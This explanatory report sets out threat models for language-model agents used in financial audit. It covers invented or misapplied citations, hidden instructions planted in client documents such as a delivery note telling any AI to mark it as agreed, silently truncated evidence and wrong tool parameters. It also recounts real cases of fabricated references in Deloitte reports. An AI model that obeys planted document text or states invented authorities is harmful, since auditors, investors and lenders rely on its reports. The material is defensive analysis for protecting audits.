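# Threat model for language-model agents in financial audit: invented authorities, planted instructions, silent truncation and wrong tool parameters

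## What an audit agent is and what auditors ask of it

An audit agent is software that uses a large language model to do part of the work of auditing a company's accounts. A language model generates text from its input one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when it can call tools to pursue a goal over several steps. For example, it might search a client's contracts, query the client's ledger, look up an accounting standard and then draft a record of the results. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, have all announced agents for their auditors.

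An audit agent can cite an authority (a standard, law, ruling or firm policy) that does not support its claim. It can also obey an instruction planted in a client's document, work from evidence that arrived incomplete without warning, or call a tool with the wrong parameters. These otherwise ordinary software faults are serious because investors and lenders rely on an audit without redoing the work.

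### What an audit tests

A company's directors prepare its financial statements, and an auditor from an outside firm gives an opinion on them. In the usual British wording, the auditor states that the accounts give "a true and fair view". To say this, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. If the directors refuse to correct a material error, or the auditor cannot get enough evidence, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, in the worst cases, gives an adverse one or none.

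Take Wexcombe Valves Ltd, an invented manufacturer with invented figures. Its ledger stores amounts in thousands of pounds, as many real ones do.

| Wexcombe Valves Ltd (invented), year end 31 March 2026 | In pounds | In the ledger's units (£000) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade receivables: 1,240 open invoices | £18.6m | 18,600 |
| Average open invoice | £15,000 | 15 |
| The 22 invoices above £100,000, together | £4.1m | 4,100 |
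| The other 1,218 invoices, together | £14.5m | 14,500 |
| Materiality | £600,000 | 600 |

Trade receivables are what customers owe. When Wexcombe's directors report £18.6m of them, they make several claims, which auditors call assertions: that the invoices are real, that the list is complete, that the sales fall in the right year, and that the customers will probably pay. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test. To check that invoices are real, an auditor starts from the ledger and looks for a delivery note or payment that supports each entry. To check completeness, the auditor has to start from the delivery notes and look for the matching invoices, because an agent that queries only the ledger cannot find a sale that nobody entered there.

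Audit evidence is the information the auditor relies on to reach conclusions about these assertions. A bank statement that comes straight from the bank is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet from the client's finance team, because the people with a motive to alter the figures have had no chance to do so.

Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could reasonably influence readers of the accounts. Wexcombe's auditor has set it at £600,000, about 3% of receivables. It takes 40 average invoices to reach that sum, but only four of the large ones, which average about £186,000. So an auditor with limited hours would probably examine all 22 large invoices and sample the other 1,218.

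How big a sample? Suppose false invoices worth £600,000 sit among those 1,218, or 4.14% of their £14.5m. One common method, monetary-unit sampling, picks individual pounds at random and examines whichever invoice each pound belongs to, so that larger invoices come up more often. The chance that *n* such picks all miss the false invoices is (1 − 0.0414)^*n*, which drops just below 5% at 71 picks. (In practice auditors plan to a threshold below materiality, to leave room for errors they do not find, and so they pick more.)

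The arithmetic assumes that whoever examines a false invoice recognises it. If an agent does the examining and misses one false invoice in five, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance of finding nothing in 71 picks rises to about 9%. Auditors call this detection risk, the risk that their procedures fail to find a material misstatement that exists. A larger sample would bring the risk back down if the agent's misses were random, but would not help if the agent missed every false invoice of a certain kind.

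An exception is an item whose evidence does not agree with the client's records. The auditor asks for an explanation, considers whether other items share the problem, and weighs the total against materiality. The auditor documents this work in a workpaper, which records the procedure, the evidence and the conclusion. The partner who signs the opinion reads many workpapers but comparatively few invoices.

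### Inside the agent

The Trusted Professional's *KPMG Further Integrates AI Agents Into Its Audit Platform Clara* describes agents as programs that use AI to interact with their environment, collect data and make decisions towards goals that people set. That definition would also cover a fair amount of older software, but the agents in this report are built in a more specific way.

An audit agent is built around a model that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot access the ledger or the client's files on its own, so the code around it, called the harness, builds its input, runs the tools and passes back the results. A tool is a function that the harness makes available, such as a ledger query, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run it, with named parameters. The most important tool for documents is retrieval, which searches a document store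 and places the passages it finds in the model's input.

The firm's instructions, the tool descriptions, the client's documents and the model's own earlier output must all fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. At roughly 40 tokens a row, Wexcombe's list of open invoices would take up about 50,000 tokens. If each invoice and its delivery note came to 1,500 tokens together, the paperwork for all 1,240 invoices would take up nearly 1.9 million. The harness therefore uses retrieval, feeding in a few documents at a time, and the model works without the others.

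### From uploaded document to drafted workpaper

Suppose an audit manager wants to know whether Wexcombe's 22 large invoices are real and belong in the year to March 2026. Wexcombe's finance team uploads a folder of PDFs containing the invoices, signed delivery notes and bank statements for April to June. The harness converts the PDFs to text, splits it into passages and indexes them for searching. It then assembles the model's first input from the firm's instructions for this test, the available tools, the year end and the manager's request.

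The model responds with a tool call such as `list_open_invoices(as_at="2026-03-31", amount_above=100)`. The 100 is correct because the ledger is in thousands. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the input, which has 22 rows totalling 4,100. The model then requests the invoice, the delivery note and the later bank receipt for the first row, and compares customer, amount and date. A payment that the bank statement links to that invoice is good evidence that the customer owed the money. With three documents for each of the 22 invoices, the test requires at least 66 documents to pass through the context window, unless some are missing. A missing document would also be a finding.

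Suppose one invoice, for £180,000, is dated 30 March 2026 but its delivery note is dated 2 April. Wexcombe may have counted a sale from next year in this year's revenue. The model should flag an exception, and it may search the firm's library for the rule on when a sale counts as revenue (IFRS 15, for a company that reports under international standards). It then drafts a workpaper with the purpose of the test, the source of the list, the result for each invoice, the exception and a proposed conclusion. The harness saves the draft for an auditor to review.

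A junior auditor who writes "agreed to delivery note" on the form has normally opened the note, but a model can write those words even if the note was never in its input. The harness's log of tool calls and results can show whether it was, provided that the firm keeps the log and someone looks at it.

### What the firms have put into use

The firms advertise agents for tasks much like the Wexcombe test. Deloitte (2026) says the agents in Omnia, its audit platform, extract data, analyse evidence, and draft documentation and "preliminary conclusions for professionals to review". KPMG (2026) adds preliminary risk assessments, the coordination of requests to clients, access to technical accounting guidance, and help with testing controls and evaluating samples. PwC Australia (2025) described agents that work together to assess risk, design the audit plan, and test balances and controls, while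 human auditors make the decisions.

How much of this happens on live audits is harder to establish. On 7 April 2026, EY (2026) announced the global roll-out of a multi-agent system, in which several agents share the work, inside Canvas, the platform its auditors use to run their engagements. According to EY, Canvas is used by 130,000 staff on 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 countries and territories. EY did not say on how many of those engagements an agent had tested anything, and it does not expect the technology to support all audit activities from end to end until 2028. PwC's auditors likewise use its platform, Aura, on every audit, but this does not show how many of those audits involve agents.

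KPMG has published figures that are closer to a count of users. On 17 November 2026 its US firm launched Clara intelligence, a set of agents inside the firm's Clara audit platform, and said that the 2026 roll-out had reached more than 125 teams in the United States and 500 worldwide. The figures don't show whether a team used the agents throughout an audit or for only a small part of it. When KPMG (2025) announced agents for Clara in April 2025, it hoped to equip 95,000 auditors. Although one figure counts teams and the other counts auditors, the contrast shows that a firm's headcount is a poor guide to how widely its agents are used.

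Deloitte also gave a headcount, saying in June 2026 that its new network of agents would equip nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff. Bloomberg Tax's *PwC Looks to Suite of New AI Tools to Transform Corporate Audits* (2025) reported in October that PwC's auditors already had access to a set of new AI tools. One of them, Evidence Match, is for payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash, according to CFO Brew (2025), or nearly all the areas where auditors test the balances themselves. Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year* noted that the tool keeps an evidence trail for each match. Again, access to a tool does not mean that auditors rely on its output.

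More ambitious systems, in which agents run most of an audit, have mostly been pilots. KPMG's UK firm had dozens of agents work on the accounts of an unnamed FTSE 250 company (one of the mid-sized companies on the London stock market) while its human team carried out the conventional audit. Cath Burnet, the firm's head of audit, said the agents' work matched the normal audit "in most cases" (Ingham, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, 2026). KPMG also claimed that the agents asked better questions than its accountants about parts of the client's finances, though people had to intervene (The Irish Times, *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*, 2026).

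The design was sensible for a trial, since the client still got an ordinary audit if the agents failed, but it provides weak evidence of accuracy. "Most cases" could mean 95% or 55%, and the remaining cases might be trivial or include an important one. Agreement with the human team also does not establish correctness, because an exception that both missed would count as a match. A stricter trial would involve planting known errors in the records and counting how many the agents reported.

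Other pilots are narrower. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported that in April 2026 KPMG planned to try "orchestration agents" on physical assets and revenue processes. These agents choose other agents for a task and launch the next steps. PwC Australia was trying its platform on five audit clients in October 2025.

The firms have only target dates for use beyond the pilots. KPMG's US firm aims to use Clara intelligence on all its private-company audits in 2027 and then extend it to public companies in phases. PwC hoped to have an integrated end-to-end process ready for audits of calendar year 2026. Its executives told Accounting Today that a single global agent platform would follow within another year and a half, which fits PwC Australia's plan to cover all its audit clients by 2028.

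Apart from speed, the firms' main argument for agents is that agents make sampling unnecessary. Burnet compared a sample to dipping a net into a river, and testing the complete population to "putting a net right across it". The argument has some merit, because if Wexcombe's auditor could examine all 1,240 invoices properly, there would be no risk of picking the wrong 71.

"Testing" can mean looking for anomalies within the ledger or comparing the ledger with outside evidence. KPMG's US firm describes automated pipelines that analyse every transaction in selected areas and flag outliers for an auditor to investigate. Running such a check over 1,240 ledger rows costs little and would probably catch a duplicate invoice or an odd date. But a false £12,000 invoice to a regular customer would look normal, and catching it requires outside evidence. KPMG says full-population analysis has shortened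 some engagements by up to three and a half weeks, partly because clients no longer had to find large volumes of supporting documents. This saves clients work, but it leaves fewer documents to support the figures unless other independent data replaces them. PwC Australia says its system will compare client data with trusted third-party data, which would partly address this problem.

Smaller firms have been slower to commit. Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI – the future of audit*, see a widening gap between Britain's six largest audit firms and the rest of the market, much of which is waiting to see what the technology costs and how regulators treat it. The two lawyers note that March 2026 guidance from the UK's Financial Reporting Council leaves the auditor responsible for the evidence and the opinion. They doubt that liability for an agent's mistake would pass to the technology's supplier,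 although nobody has yet tested this.

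## Who and what can make the agent wrong

The auditor is responsible for the audit opinion regardless of what software helped to form it, so the audit firm needs to know how an agent could mislead it. A threat model sets out what needs protecting, who could damage it and how. Security engineers usually build one with an attacker in mind, but an audit firm also has to include people who mean no harm, because an agent that accidentally loses half a contract can reach the same wrong answer as one that somebody tricked into ignoring that half.

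### What the firm has to protect

Evidence needs both integrity and completeness. It has integrity if what the model reads matches the source, and it is complete if nothing relevant was lost on the way. Software that converts PDFs to text damages integrity if it turns £180,000 into £18,000. If a contract arrives without its last ten pages, the evidence is incomplete. This is usually harder to notice than a garbled figure, which will often conflict with another document, because missing pages leave no text to compare.

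The audit opinion can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. An agent might read all of Wexcombe's documents correctly and then apply an accounting rule that doesn't exist.

The firm also has a duty of confidentiality. Clients give their auditors payroll data, board minutes and plans for unannounced deals. An agent that can read those files and also send messages or search the web could leak them, and an attacker could plant an instruction to do so.

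### Where untrusted material comes in

The table lists the ways text and data could reach an agent testing Wexcombe's receivables, with a plausible mishap for each.

| Route into the agent | Who shapes what arrives | What could happen at Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|
| Files the client uploads | The client's finance team and directors | The bank statement for May is missing |
| The ledger | The same people, and whoever set up the accounting software | Amounts are in thousands and the agent asks in pounds |
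| Invoices, contracts and delivery notes from outside | Suppliers and customers, and the client if it passes them on | A delivery note contains text telling any AI to mark it as agreed |
| The firm's library of standards and policies | The firm's technical staff | The search returns a policy that the firm has withdrawn |
| Last year's workpapers | Last year's audit team | A customer's payment terms have since changed |
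| Web search | Anyone who can publish a page | A blog misstates when a sale counts as revenue |
| Instructions and requests | The tool's designers and the audit manager | The request leaves out the year end |
| The model, the document converter and the connectors | Software vendors | An update shortens the results that reach the model |

The agent's own writing can also mislead it. If the agent summarises a customer's contract, the summary carries whatever was wrong with the contract back into its input or into another agent's. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, describes this as amplification risk, where a small error grows as one component after another processes it. The agent's understanding of its task can also drift if the system keeps compressing the original request to save space in the context window.

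### The people behind the material

Honest clients will probably cause most of the agent's errors. Wexcombe's finance team might scan a delivery note sideways, upload one bank statement twice and spell a customer's name three ways. A language model may also have written some of the client's papers. Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the audit firm MHA, said in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations and technical papers, including preliminary assessments of accounting treatments. Such a paper could contain a rule that the client's software invented, and the auditor's agent might then repeat the rule and cite the paper, a real document in the client's folder, as its source.

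Directors who want to hide a misstatement are the most capable opponents. They control several of the routes in the table, they know where the false figures are, and after a few years they have a good idea of what their auditor will ask for. They might also be able to buy a similar model and rehearse with it. They only need the agent to pass over one item, such as the £180,000 invoice with the April delivery note, and they can achieve that without taking control of the agent or stealing anything.

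A supplier or customer has less access, because its documents normally reach the auditor through the client. It may be colluding with the directors, for instance by signing for goods that never arrived, or it may have no interest in the audit. For example, a supplier could put text on an invoice to persuade the customer's automated payment system to approve payment, and the auditor's agent would read the same text months later.

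The audit team can mislead its own agent by asking for the wrong thing or supplying the wrong background. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as context, but some of its facts about the company are out of date, so the output omits important considerations. The team also decides at certain points whether the agent may continue, and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces, makes people more likely to approve a step without checking it.

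Vendors can change how the agent behaves without touching the client's file. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists 32 threats to AI systems at financial institutions, and one is that a provider retrains a model or changes its default settings without telling anyone. The firm's tests of the old version may then no longer apply. The problem is worse for firms that build little themselves. Daniel Clark chairs the technology faculty board at ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he said that most AI tools now used in audit are features added to existing products, and he wanted the regulator to say what firms should ask their vendors. His colleague Ian Pay pointed out that smaller firms rely heavily on outside suppliers for their audit methods as well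 as their software.

### Accidents, attacks and forgeries

Three of the four failures can happen without an attacker, even when the client is honest. A model can cite a standard that doesn't support its claim, a tool can cut off a long result, and the agent can send a query with the wrong units. Only the planted instruction requires someone to write it, and that person may have been targeting another company's software.

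An attacker can also cause the other failures, with varying success. Directors who know that a tool returns only the start of a long document can put an awkward clause near the end. FINOS also lists crafted inputs that lead an agent to choose the wrong tool or put harmful parameters into a legitimate call. Making an agent invent an authority on demand is harder, though a director could write a confident memo with a false citation and hope that the agent copies it.

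The difference matters most when a firm measures its agent's reliability. Suppose the agent misreads one document in 1,000 in a test on ordinary client files. That rate is a useful estimate for an honest client whose files resemble those in the test. It is of little use for a dishonest client, who needs only one misread document and can try many versions until one works. Accidental errors may also go in either direction, and some will produce an odd result that makes an auditor look again, whereas a dishonest client will aim for an error that makes the audit find no problem.

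Forged evidence is a separate problem from planted instructions, although the same director might try both. If someone at Wexcombe forges a customer's signature on a delivery note, the agent can read the note perfectly and still reach the wrong answer, and so can a careful human. A planted instruction tries to change what the agent does, and it can appear in a genuine invoice with correct figures. A human who noticed a sentence telling an AI to report no exceptions would become more suspicious of the client. As a rough test, a forgery might still deceive an attentive auditor who read every word of the document, but a planted instruction would almost certainly fail.

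Protecting the model from planted instructions does not stop forgeries, which must be checked against evidence obtained directly from an outside party such as the bank. Comparing documents helps only if different people produced them, because a forger who supplies the invoice, the delivery note and the remittance advice will make sure they agree.

AI is making forgery easier, but it is unclear how much forged evidence reaches auditors. City AM cites a finding by SAP Concur, an expenses software company, that Google searches for "AI receipts" rose by 340% between September and November 2025. More searches don't necessarily mean more fraud, and fake expense receipts are usually small relative to an auditor's materiality threshold. Shaunak said MHA had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, still thought that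 auditors might need to be present when a client generates key evidence if the risk grows. That would be a big change for firms whose agents work from uploaded folders.

### Why a missed exception is worse than a false alarm

When an agent wrongly reports an exception, an auditor looks at the item, finds the matching document and moves on. The mistake wastes perhaps half an hour and somewhat annoys the client. If the auditor doesn't see the error, the client has a strong reason to point it out. When the agent fails to report a real exception, the workpaper looks just like the workpaper for a correct invoice. Nobody has a reason to open the file again, and a client who is hiding something won't mention it.

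False alarms become dangerous in large numbers. If 60 of an agent's 62 exceptions turn out to be nothing, the auditor will probably give the other two too little attention and may miss a real problem. A firm therefore can't simply tune its agent to report everything.

Auditors have a standard way to reason about misses. Audit risk is the chance of giving a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, and a simple model treats it as a product:

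audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, before counting any checks by the company. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Suppose the product of these two risks is 0.5, and the auditor plans enough work to hold detection risk at 10%. Audit risk is then 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%.

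Now suppose an agent examines the evidence and has an independent 5% chance of not recognising the misstatement when the evidence shows it. The audit finds the misstatement only if the planned work reaches it (90%) and the agent recognises it (95%). The chance of both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Detection risk therefore rises from 10% to 14.5%, and audit risk from 5% to 7.25%.

The firm could compensate with more work. To bring detection risk back to 10%, it would have to cut the chance that the planned work never reaches the misstatement from 10% to about 5.3%. With the sampling method and false invoices from the Wexcombe example, that means 70 picks instead of 55. The extra picks don't reduce the 5% itself, which here represents the agent's inability to recognize one kind of false invoice. If the agent's chance of missing the misstatement were 10% or higher, no sample would be large enough.

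The agent can also lower audit risk under the same arithmetic. Suppose it can examine so many more items that the chance of never reaching the misstatement falls from 10% to 2%. Detection risk is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%, and audit risk is 3.45%, lower than without the agent. The FRC accepts this reasoning and says a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if overall audit risk is lower than with the alternatives. It also cautions that results covering a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing. It adds that nobody may be able to compare the two quantitatively, which would make the 2% here a guess.

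All the model's inputs are judgements of this kind. A firm rarely learns how many of its clean opinions were wrong, so it can't check the 5% against experience. The model also assumes that accounts contain either one material misstatement or none, whereas real accounts may contain several small errors that are material only when added together. It also leaves out the human reviewer, who may catch some of what the agent misses.

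Independence is the weakest assumption, because the directors most likely to misstate the accounts are also the most likely to try to fool the agent. If a determined finance director raises the agent's chance of a miss from 5% to 50%, detection risk on that audit becomes 55% and audit risk becomes 27.5%. An average taken over honest clients would not show this increase.

### One fault on many audits

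The calculation covers a single audit, but a firm uses the same agent on many. Suppose 200 audits each contain a material misstatement, and the agent has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the firm will overlook about ten misstatements, and rarely fewer than four or more than 16. If the 5% is instead the chance that the tool has a fault affecting every audit, such as a document converter that drops the minus sign from credit notes, the expected number of misses is still ten, but the firm will miss either none or all 200.

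Real faults fall somewhere between these cases, since a dropped minus sign matters only in audits where credit notes matter. Human auditors also repeat one another's mistakes, particularly when they follow the same faulty checklist. But two juniors in different offices will usually read an ambiguous contract differently, and a manager who sees both files may notice. Two copies of an agent with the same model and instructions are much more likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement could wrongly reassure the manager. A fault in the underlying model could even affect competing firms that buy from the same provider.

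The firm can at least correct a central tool once for everyone. If it has kept the logs, it can find out which audits the fault affected. By then, though, partners may have signed many of the audit opinions.

### What the regulator's taxonomy covers

The FRC published its guidance on 30 March 2026, the first from any audit regulator specifically on generative and agentic AI, according to ICAEW. It divides the risks to audit quality into three categories:

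- **Deficient output.** The tool produces something wrong or incomplete.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but the auditor misreads it. For example, an auditor asks a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, then treats the result as a summary of everything in them.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and the auditor uses it as the firm intended, but the firm's method doesn't meet auditing standards.

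Under deficient output, the guidance lists five faults in what a language model writes. Hallucinations are information the model made up. Omissions leave out what should be there, and distortions misrepresent the meaning or emphasis of a source. Faulty reasoning reaches conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, and inconsistencies contradict another part of the output or, without good reason, an earlier output.

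The guidance traces these deficiencies to limited computing power and four limitations of the models themselves. Models lack "semantic awareness", meaning they reproduce patterns in language without truly understanding it. They depend on training data that may be wrong or out of date. Their capacity is finite, so they can learn only so many patterns and must spread their attention unevenly over what they read. Their context window is also finite, so important detail may be left out. Researchers disagree about whether models understand anything, but an auditor can use the list without settling that question.

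The taxonomy covers accidental failures fairly well. An invented authority is a hallucination, and a real authority that doesn't support the claim is a distortion or faulty reasoning. Truncated evidence leads to an omission, although the guidance doesn't distinguish losses the system reports from those it doesn't. A query in pounds sent to a ledger kept in thousands fits what the FRC calls interface risk, which includes two components interpreting the same content differently.

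The guidance does not address planted instructions. It mentions cybersecurity as a risk of using AI, with client data going into cloud applications as its example, but then covers only risks to audit quality. It neither describes nor names prompt injection, the usual term for text that a model is given as material but treats as an instruction. The closest entries concern "misleading" information. An invoice containing planted instructions would fall under one heading if an auditor uploaded it and under another if the agent fetched it from a database, but neither heading covers a client who wants the agent to fail.

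The omission is hard to justify on the guidance's own terms, because an instruction that makes an agent hide an exception directly damages audit quality, whether or not it also counts as a cybersecurity matter. None of the three specialists ICAEW quoted on the guidance raised the point. Clark's main complaint was that automation bias got a single paragraph, on page 35, although the term appears briefly on several pages.

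### What the security lists add and leave out

Prompt injection ranks first on the best-known security list, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models appeared in August. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed and that this edition drew on thousands of real incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security company Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and the incidents counted for one-quarter.

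Two risks that matter to auditors ranked differently in the vote and in the incident record. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. Misinformation, which includes hallucination, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh.

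OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to companies working hard to stop injection, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier methods or if victims never noticed. An audit firm should be especially careful about being reassured by it, because a successful injection would leave a clean workpaper and nothing to report. The high count for misinformation is easier to interpret, and suggests that a firm will meet unsupported claims more often than it expects. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the entry from the previous edition, includes a medical chatbot whose bad advice harms patients and leads to a successful lawsuit, with no attacker involved.

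*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a companion list for agents, ranks goal hijack first and gives the example of hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. Tool misuse is second. Lower entries include cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through an automated pipeline, and human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. A fluent workpaper can persuade an audit partner in the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

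FINOS's catalogue comes closest to covering all four failures. It includes instructions hidden in retrieved documents, fabricated citations, and answers missing a caveat that the context window cut off. But it treats wrong tool parameters only as the result of an attack, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as an agent passing the wrong amount because it didn't account for the ledger being in thousands.

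| Failure | FRC | OWASP | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported authority or evidence | Hallucination, distortion, faulty reasoning | Misinformation | Fabricated facts and citations |
| Planted instruction | Absent | Prompt injection, goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Silent truncation | Omission, finite context window | No heading of its own | Caveats cut off by the context window |
| Wrong tool parameters | Interface risk | Tool misuse, mainly where it does damage | Only as an attack |

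The security lists mostly cover harmful actions by agents, such as leaking a file or deleting a record. An audit agent can do its worst damage with a read-only query that returns too few rows. None of the headings separates errors that make an agent report too much from those that make it report too little, or mentions materiality, so a firm that adopts one of these lists still has to work out which faults could change an audit opinion.

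Research on financial agents also emphasizes action. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 ways in which an attack on one layer of an agent-based payment system can cause harm in another. It focuses on agents that carry out transactions with little or no human approval, and covers hallucination only when it has specific consequences for financial security. Most audit agents would fall into the paper's lowest level of autonomy, where software analyses and recommends but people take every action.

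## Invented and misapplied authorities

An agent that only makes recommendations can still mislead an auditor if a recommendation rests on a rule that does not exist. The manager who reviews the workpaper usually knows the main rules but not every paragraph number, so a false reference to "IFRS 15, paragraph 81" looks much like a real one.

### Why a model invents a source

A model generates a citation as it does any other text, one likely token at a time, and looks nothing up unless it calls a search tool. It learns the strict patterns of citations very well because they are so common in its training data, but the details of any one source may appear there only a few times. When it has to cite a study of nurses' pay, it can combine a researcher who works in that field with a plausible title and journal. Each part fits the parts before it, even if no such study exists.

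Models do best on well-known works, as we would expect if this account is right. In tests reported in *GhostCite* (2026), models invented about 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. Real references also tended to recur when the researchers repeated a request, while invented ones tended to change.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models got titles right most often and digital identifiers least often, and were also unreliable on volume and page numbers. A model can predict some words of a title from the others, but it can't work out page numbers from a paper's subject. Models probably have the same difficulty with paragraph numbers in accounting standards. A model trained on a great deal of text about IFRS 15 is unlikely to overlook the standard entirely, but it might well cite the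 wrong paragraph for the main rule or miss a recent amendment. This is an inference from research on academic citations, since neither study tested accounting standards.

Training may also reward guessing. Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Raconteur that current training "incentivises guessing over expressing uncertainty". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Vempala and his co-authors propose penalising errors, but an audit firm can't retrain its supplier's model.

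A firm can control whether it asks an agent for citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that no model offered citations unless the prompt called for them. He concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them. This seems too strong, because a model that cites nothing can still state a false rule, but it matters for workpaper templates. A template with a compulsory "authority" box requires a citation even when the agent has found nothing suitable.

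### Five false citations for one sale

Wexcombe's £180,000 invoice of 30 March was for valves delivered on 2 April. If the contract passes title on delivery and Wexcombe reports under international standards, the sale belongs in the next financial year. Paragraph 31 of IFRS 15 requires a company to recognise revenue when the customer obtains control of the goods. Paragraph 38 lists indicators of that moment, including legal title, physical possession and the seller's right to payment.

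The agent's draft could cite the wrong thing in at least five ways. The workpaper wording below is invented.

| Fault | The workpaper's wording | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | "IFRIC 31, *Goods Invoiced before Dispatch*, permits revenue at the invoice date." | There is no such interpretation |
| Wrong paragraph number | "Revenue belongs in April, when the customer obtained control (IFRS 15.81)." | The rule is in paragraph 31; paragraph 81 concerns discounts on bundles |
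| Unsupported claim | "Wexcombe had a right to payment on 30 March, so revenue belongs in March (IFRS 15.38)." | The right to payment is only one indicator, and title and possession point to April |
| Superseded version | "Revenue belongs in April, when the risks and rewards passed (IAS 18.14)." | IFRS 15 replaced IAS 18 in 2018 |
| Wrong framework | "Revenue belongs in April, when control passed (ASC 606-10-25-30)." | This is the American rule |

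The drafts with the wrong paragraph, the old standard and the American rule all reach the right answer, so a reviewer who checked only the conclusion would approve them. The harm here would be a messy file, but with a lease it could be a material error. Under IAS 17, the old international standard, a tenant could keep an ordinary warehouse lease off its balance sheet. IFRS 16 has required companies to show most leases as liabilities since 2019, and an agent that applied the old rule would not flag a missing liability. American rules also put the lease on the balance sheet but usually spread its cost over the lease term differently, so an agent that applied them would get the annual expense wrong.

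The same confusion can affect the audit work itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, generally requires the auditor to confirm receivables with customers or get equally direct evidence from an outside source. The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) leave more of that choice to the auditor. An agent that cited an ISA on a PCAOB audit could wrongly justify skipping a required test.

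### What happened at Deloitte, EY and KPMG

Four published reports from three large accounting firms, none of them an audit opinion, contain false references. Deloitte wrote two as consulting work for governments, and EY and KPMG each published one to promote their expertise.

Deloitte's Australian firm reviewed the IT system that applies penalties to welfare recipients and delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist passed on an academic's complaint about the references. According to correspondence released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report cited a law journal article that nobody could find and two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title and cited it for a point about modular software design, although the complaint described the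 article as an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. Its staff had given AI tools the full source list and draft footnotes, and asked the tools to complete the citations and format them to a style guide. They had also asked the tools to shorten a summary of a court case. On this account, the errors arose in what looked like clerical work, even though the model already had the real sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others. An audit agent could spoil a correct citation in the same way while tidying a workpaper, so a firm should check the final text as well as the first draft.

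Deloitte wrote that the employment department knew the cause of the errors, but the department replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm issued a corrected report in September 2025. Another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

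News coverage has sometimes confused Deloitte's refund with the A$440,000 value of the contract, as Raconteur does. The department's letter demanded a refund of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract's value. The Australian Greens were campaigning against Deloitte, but their press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), gives the same figure to the nearest dollar and attributes it to the Finance Department's evidence to the Senate.

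Deloitte produced a 526-page health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, from the local news outlet The Independent, identified at least four citations that did not exist or appeared not to. One was a cost-effectiveness study of a programme to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Another citation linked to a different article on a journal's website. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the journal's owner confirmed it had never published the cited paper. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations", and it stood by its recommendations.

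A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which declined to investigate. According to Ricochet and The Independent, the regulator explained in a May 2026 letter that it did not regulate Deloitte's consulting company, which held the contract, and that the work was management consulting with no element of an audit.

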